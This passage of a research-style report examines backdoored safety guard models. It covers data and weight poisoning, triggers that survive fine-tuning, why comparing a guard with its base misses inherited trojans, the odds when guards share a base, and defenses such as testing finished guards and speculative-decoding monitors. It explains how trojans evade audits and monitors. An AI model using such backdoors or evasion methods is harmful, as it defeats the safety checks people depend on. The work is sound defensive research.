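The poisoned examples make up about 0.1% of the set of 33,000. Someone who read 100 random examples would have about a 9% chance of seeing a poisoned one, or about 62% if they read 1,000. But a language model could read all 33,000, which would be far harder with a pretraining dataset. Bowers and colleagues didn't test that kind of review.

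Poisoning sometimes made the guards miss more harmful questions wrapped in fake system messages or official-looking notices, which could alert testers to the trojan. This side effect often disappeared when the training set also contained correctly labelled attacks of that type, as a real guard's training set well might. Testers who only look for jailbreaks could therefore miss the trojan.

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for a Llama guard with 1 billion parameters. The share of toxic prompts that the guard labelled safe rose from 45% to 83% (89% in the abstract), while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%. The guard was already letting through almost half of the toxic prompts before the attack, so this is weaker evidence about good guards than the results from Bowers and colleagues.

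Tong and colleagues also attacked models that grade answers from 1 to 5. When the attacker could write training examples but not choose their labels, the trojaned grader gave the attacker's answers the top grade at most 1.25% of the time. When the attacker could also choose the labels, it did so 10% to 85% of the time, depending on the trigger. An attacker could realistically control the labels used to train a guard because, as Souly and colleagues note, developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors.

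### Whether a classifier inherits its base's trojan

In early experiments on small models, fine-tuning did not reliably destroy trojans, so a trojan that an audit of the base model misses may survive in the guards built from it.

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted a trojan in BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, then fine-tuned it on clean data to filter toxic posts. The triggers were rare fragments such as "cf" and "mn". They developed the trojan using a different set of toxic posts from the one used to train the filters, but 96.7% to 100% of toxic posts with the triggers passed, compared with 7.3% for a filter made from clean BERT. The trojaned filters did as well as the clean one on ordinary posts.

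This attack prepared the weights to withstand fine-tuning, but a trojan without that preparation still let through 74% to 80% of the triggered posts. Rare triggers survive because they seldom appear in clean fine-tuning data, so training barely changes the weights that represent them.

Fine-tuning with larger steps and smaller batches weakened the trojans. The share that passed fell to 82–91% for the prepared attack and 50–57% for the plain one. Spam filters were harder to attack. Even when the attackers had the filter's own training data, only 58% of triggered spam got through without a large loss of accuracy on ordinary email.

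In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) planted trojans in image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for classifiers to use. A traffic-sign classifier built on one of these encoders had an attack success rate of 99%. The trojans usually lowered the finished classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, failed to detect the trojans in the finished classifiers. However, training changed only the classifier on top, not the encoder, so these trojans didn't have to survive fine-tuning.

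There is less evidence for large language models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trojan that makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. Fine-tuning the model to classify news articles reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. The classifier's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. But a guard that printed its system prompt would fail visibly, and a trojan that produces a false verdict might survive fine-tuning better or worse than this one.

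In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan in Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned the model again to plant a second, and checked what happened to the first. Across 115 experiments, the second round of training erased about 56% of the original trojans. About 15% still worked fully and 10% partly. In the other 19%, the original trigger now set off the new payload. (The paper prints the last three figures without percent signs, but the four total 100 only if they are all percentages.) Training a guard on clean data doesn't plant a second trojan, so the proportions could be quite different.

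No one appears to have published the direct test, which would be to fine-tune a trojaned large language model into a guard on clean data and count how many harmful messages containing the trigger get past it. Bowers and colleagues leave attacks on a guard's base model to future work. The closest experiments are still those on toxicity filters made from BERT and similar models.

### When the base only recognises the trigger

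An attacker doesn't need to know what a future guard will be asked to classify. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to react to six rare tokens. Normally, such a model turns a text x into a list of numbers f(x) that depends on its content. With a trigger t in the text, the trojaned models always produced the same list:

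f(x with t) = v(t), for every x.

In the base model, the response to the trigger, v(t), has no particular meaning. To make a classifier, a developer adds an output layer g and fine-tunes the whole model on clean labelled posts, so the verdict becomes g(f(x)). If the fine-tuned model still turns triggered text into roughly v(t), the verdict is always g(v(t)), whatever the rest of the post contains.

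When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models to detect toxic posts, triggers made the BERT classifier label 91.9% of toxic posts as harmless, and the RoBERTa classifier 100%. Accuracy on ordinary posts didn't fall. These are the highest rates from five training runs. The label a trigger produced varied from run to run, so an attacker would need several triggers and would have to try them on the finished guard.

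A base audit could easily miss this kind of trojan. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues looks for repeated answers or insecure code, and this base model may produce neither. An auditor could search for tokens that make the model's activations almost independent of the surrounding text, but only after deciding to look for that effect.

It isn't clear how well the attack would work on current guards. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers had a new output layer with random starting weights, while Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe" as text, as its base model would. However, Huang and colleagues found rerouted trojans, which show that a large language model can keep recognising a trigger while fine-tuning changes what the trigger does. In one model, further training restored normal answers to triggered prompts, but the J-lens still showed traces of the trigger in the intermediate layers.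 Khilar cites a study in which models finished representing a trigger within the first quarter of their layers. If guard training mainly changes later layers, the guard would probably still be able to recognise the trigger.

Some trojans stay dormant in the released checkpoint and appear only after someone fine-tunes or quantises it (stores its weights at lower precision). *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) both describe trojans that fine-tuning activates. To look for dormant trojans, an auditor has to test the finished guard in the exact form in which it will run.

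### What comparing a guard with its base leaves out

An auditor might hope to settle the matter by subtracting the base's weights from the guard's. Let C be the weights a clean base would have had, T the trojan's contribution, and G the change from guard training. Then

W(guard) − W(base) = (C + T + G) − (C + T) = G.

Comparing a guard with its base can reveal a trojan that guard training added, but it gives the same result whether or not the base already had one, because an inherited trojan is in both models and cancels out. Khilar and Bulut both assume a trusted base for this reason. Bulut's other check, which lists words that the suspect model makes more likely than the base does, has the same weakness, since a payload that both models favour equally won't appear on the list.

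An audit of the base looks for T and a comparison looks for G, so it makes sense to do both. Even together, they could miss a trojan like the one from Zhang and colleagues, where the base has only a fixed reaction to the trigger and G comes from ordinary training on clean data. An auditor would have to see the guard's verdicts on triggered messages to discover their combined effect.

### How a shared trojan changes the odds

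Suppose a company runs two guards and blocks a message if either flags it. If each guard misses 5% of harmful messages and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss one is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Now suppose both guards have the same base. Let p be the probability that this base has a trojan that blinds both, and suppose the attacker knows the trigger. If the trojan exists, the attacker always gets past both guards. Otherwise, the chance is the usual 0.25%. The overall probability is

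p + (1 − p) × 0.0025.

This comes to about 0.37% if p is 0.12%, and about 1.25% if p is 1%. Both values of p are probably too high here, because they cover any trojan in the base, not only one that blinds both guards.

The table gives the chance of getting past different numbers of guards with the same base.

| Guards | No trojan | p = 0.12% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.37% | 1.25% |
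| 3 | 0.013% | 0.13% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.12% | 1.00% |

Adding more guards from the same base can't bring the overall probability below p. If the base has no trojan, a third guard makes the attacker's chance 20 times smaller. But if p is 1%, the third guard lowers the overall probability only from 1.25% to 1.01%.

These averages combine two different situations. Two guards stop about 399 in 400 harmful messages if the base is clean, but none that contain the trigger if the base is trojaned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that every deployment of the checkpoint shares the weakness, so the guards would fail in many places at once. Anyone who learns the trigger can use it, including people who had no part in planting it.

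Fine-tuning may weaken the trojan. Suppose it works on only 40% of triggered messages in each guard, as the trojan in *MetaBackdoor* did after fine-tuning. Each guard would then miss 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 43% of triggered harmful messages, and both would miss about 18% if their failures were independent. With p at 1%, the overall probability that both miss such a message would fall from 1.25% to about 0.43%. But if the base has the trojan, an attacker who can keep trying would need only five or six attempts on average to get past both guards.

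A miss rate of 5% may be optimistic. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better ones at judging prompts, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts. Two independent guards with that miss rate would both miss 0.92% of unsafe prompts.

It is also doubtful that the guards fail independently. *TRACE* also reports that guards remain vulnerable to prompts encoded in schemes such as Base64, and two guards will probably miss many of the same encoded prompts. If each guard misses 5% overall, but the second misses 30% of the prompts the first misses, they jointly miss 1.5%. A 0.12% chance of a shared trojan raises that only to about 1.6%. A company with guards like these has more to gain from reducing their ordinary misses than from ruling out a shared trojan, which matters most when the guards otherwise miss very little.

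### What to add to the base audit

Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. The table compares the main options for guards.

| Measure | What it covers | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing each finished guard | Trojans from guard training, and inherited ones that change verdicts | Triggers outside the search | A new audit for every guard and update |
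| Records of weights and data | Swapped files, and the source of a known trigger | Dishonest suppliers and poison nobody has noticed | Low for hashes, higher for complete data records |
| A guard from an unrelated base | A trojan in only one of the bases | Poisoned text or labels that both guards learned from | Running another model, and more false alarms |
| Run-time monitoring | Trojans that activate in use | Dormant trojans, and ones that the monitor's reference model shares | Low if the service already computes the signal |

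A finished guard is easier to test than a pretrained base because it gives only a few verdicts. Kurita and colleagues inserted each word in the vocabulary into a sample of texts, then plotted how often the word changed the verdict against how common it was. For toxicity and sentiment, the triggers stood out as rare words that almost always changed the verdict. For spam, where the attack was weaker, the triggers were harder to pick out.

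A similar test of 32,000 tokens on 50 harmful messages would take 1.6 million verdicts, but each verdict might be only one token long. The test would miss most triggers that need several words. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a language model could repeatedly guess the trigger phrase, using the guard's probabilities as a guide, but they haven't tested the idea.

A guard's training needs a new audit whenever the guard changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard from the company Sangfor that went through seven versions, all built on Qwen3-1.7B. A single audit of the base model would apply to all seven, but each version's training would need its own. Updating the guard might not remove a trojan inherited from the base model, since every version starts from that same model.

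Besides hashes, the developer should record who supplied and labelled each training example. These records won't reveal a trojan by themselves, but they can help identify every guard that might be affected if someone later discovers a trigger. Bowers and colleagues also suggest restricting which employees can access a guard's training data.

**Using an unrelated base.** Alternatives are easy to find. The public guards in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) include ones built from Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. If the second guard comes from an unrelated base, an attacker who knows a trigger for the first base still has to get past the second guard by chance. With p at 1% and a 5% miss rate, the probability of getting past both is

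(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) × 0.05 ≈ 0.30%.

This is lower than the 0.37% for two guards whose shared base has passed an audit. Auditing the first base as well would lower the figure only to about 0.26%. If the independence assumption is roughly right, a company that can afford only one measure may gain more from a second base than from an audit.

Blocking a message when either of two guards flags it blocks more harmless messages than using one guard alone. PolyGuard-8B wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe prompts in *TRACE*. Two independent guards with that false alarm rate would together flag about 17%.

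Separately trained models can share a trojan if their developers collected the same poisoned web pages. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that poisons fine-tuning data, works across model families, and can plant trojans. Two guards trained on the same public safety dataset could therefore share a trojan even if their bases are unrelated. A 0.1% chance of this would raise the 0.30% to about 0.40%.

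**Monitoring in use.** Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, get a warning signal from speculative decoding, which many services already use to speed up their models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the main model and the draft give to token x, the chance of accepting a proposed token is

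α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

When a trigger activates a trojan in the main model, a clean draft model keeps proposing normal text, so the main model usually rejects more of it. The monitor raises an alarm if the acceptance rate for a request is outside its normal range. Wen and colleagues report that this method reliably detected four kinds of trojan in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The company can send suspicious requests to a safer model and continue to serve the rest.

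They also prove that an attacker can't hide a strong trojan from a good draft:

drop in α ≥ (attack success rate × δ) − 2D,

where δ is how far the payload moves the model's probabilities and D is the normal disagreement between the model and the draft. Both range from 0 to 1. If the trojan always works, δ is 0.9 and D is 0.2, the acceptance rate falls by at least 0.5. If the trojan works 40% of the time, the right-hand side is negative and the formula guarantees nothing.

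The signal is less useful for a guard than for an assistant, because a guard's short answers provide far fewer tokens to judge by. Suppose the guard normally gives "unsafe" a probability of 90% for a harmful message, and a clean draft trained for the same task gives it 80%. The guard would then accept the draft's proposed verdict 90% of the time. If a trigger makes the guard give "safe" a probability of 99%, acceptance falls to 21%. But the guard also rejects one proposal in ten on ordinary harmful messages, so a single rejection is weak evidence of a trigger.

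The draft model also has to be free of the same trojan. Wen and colleagues used draft models from the main model's family, and a developer may well have trained both on the same web text. Because the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a trojan hardly depends on model size, a small draft model could have learned it too. The acceptance rate might then stay the same or rise, so Wen and colleagues recommend also flagging unusually high agreement. That wouldn't help if both models confidently wrote "safe", because they also agree on ordinary safe messages.

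### The strongest claim for a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the only evidence is a clean audit of the base, the safety case can show that a search with a stated detection rate found no trojan of the tested kinds in a particular file, but it can't show the same for the guards built from that base.

A developer who had also taken the other measures could make a stronger claim:

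- The developer built guard A from the audited file, as the hashes confirm, and reviewed all of its training data.
- In tests on the finished guard, no candidate trigger let through more than a stated share of the harmful messages that the guard normally blocks.
- Guard B comes from an unrelated base and has no known training data in common with guard A, so a trojan in only one of the bases should leave the other guard working.
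- A monitor with its own reference model checks the assistant's answers for signs that a trojan has activated.

The developer could add an estimate of how often an attacker with a trigger would get past both guards, such as the 0.30% above. The estimate should come with the prior, each guard's measured miss rate, and how often the guards miss the same messages. The developer can measure that overlap on ordinary harmful messages, but no one can yet measure how often two guards would share a trojan.
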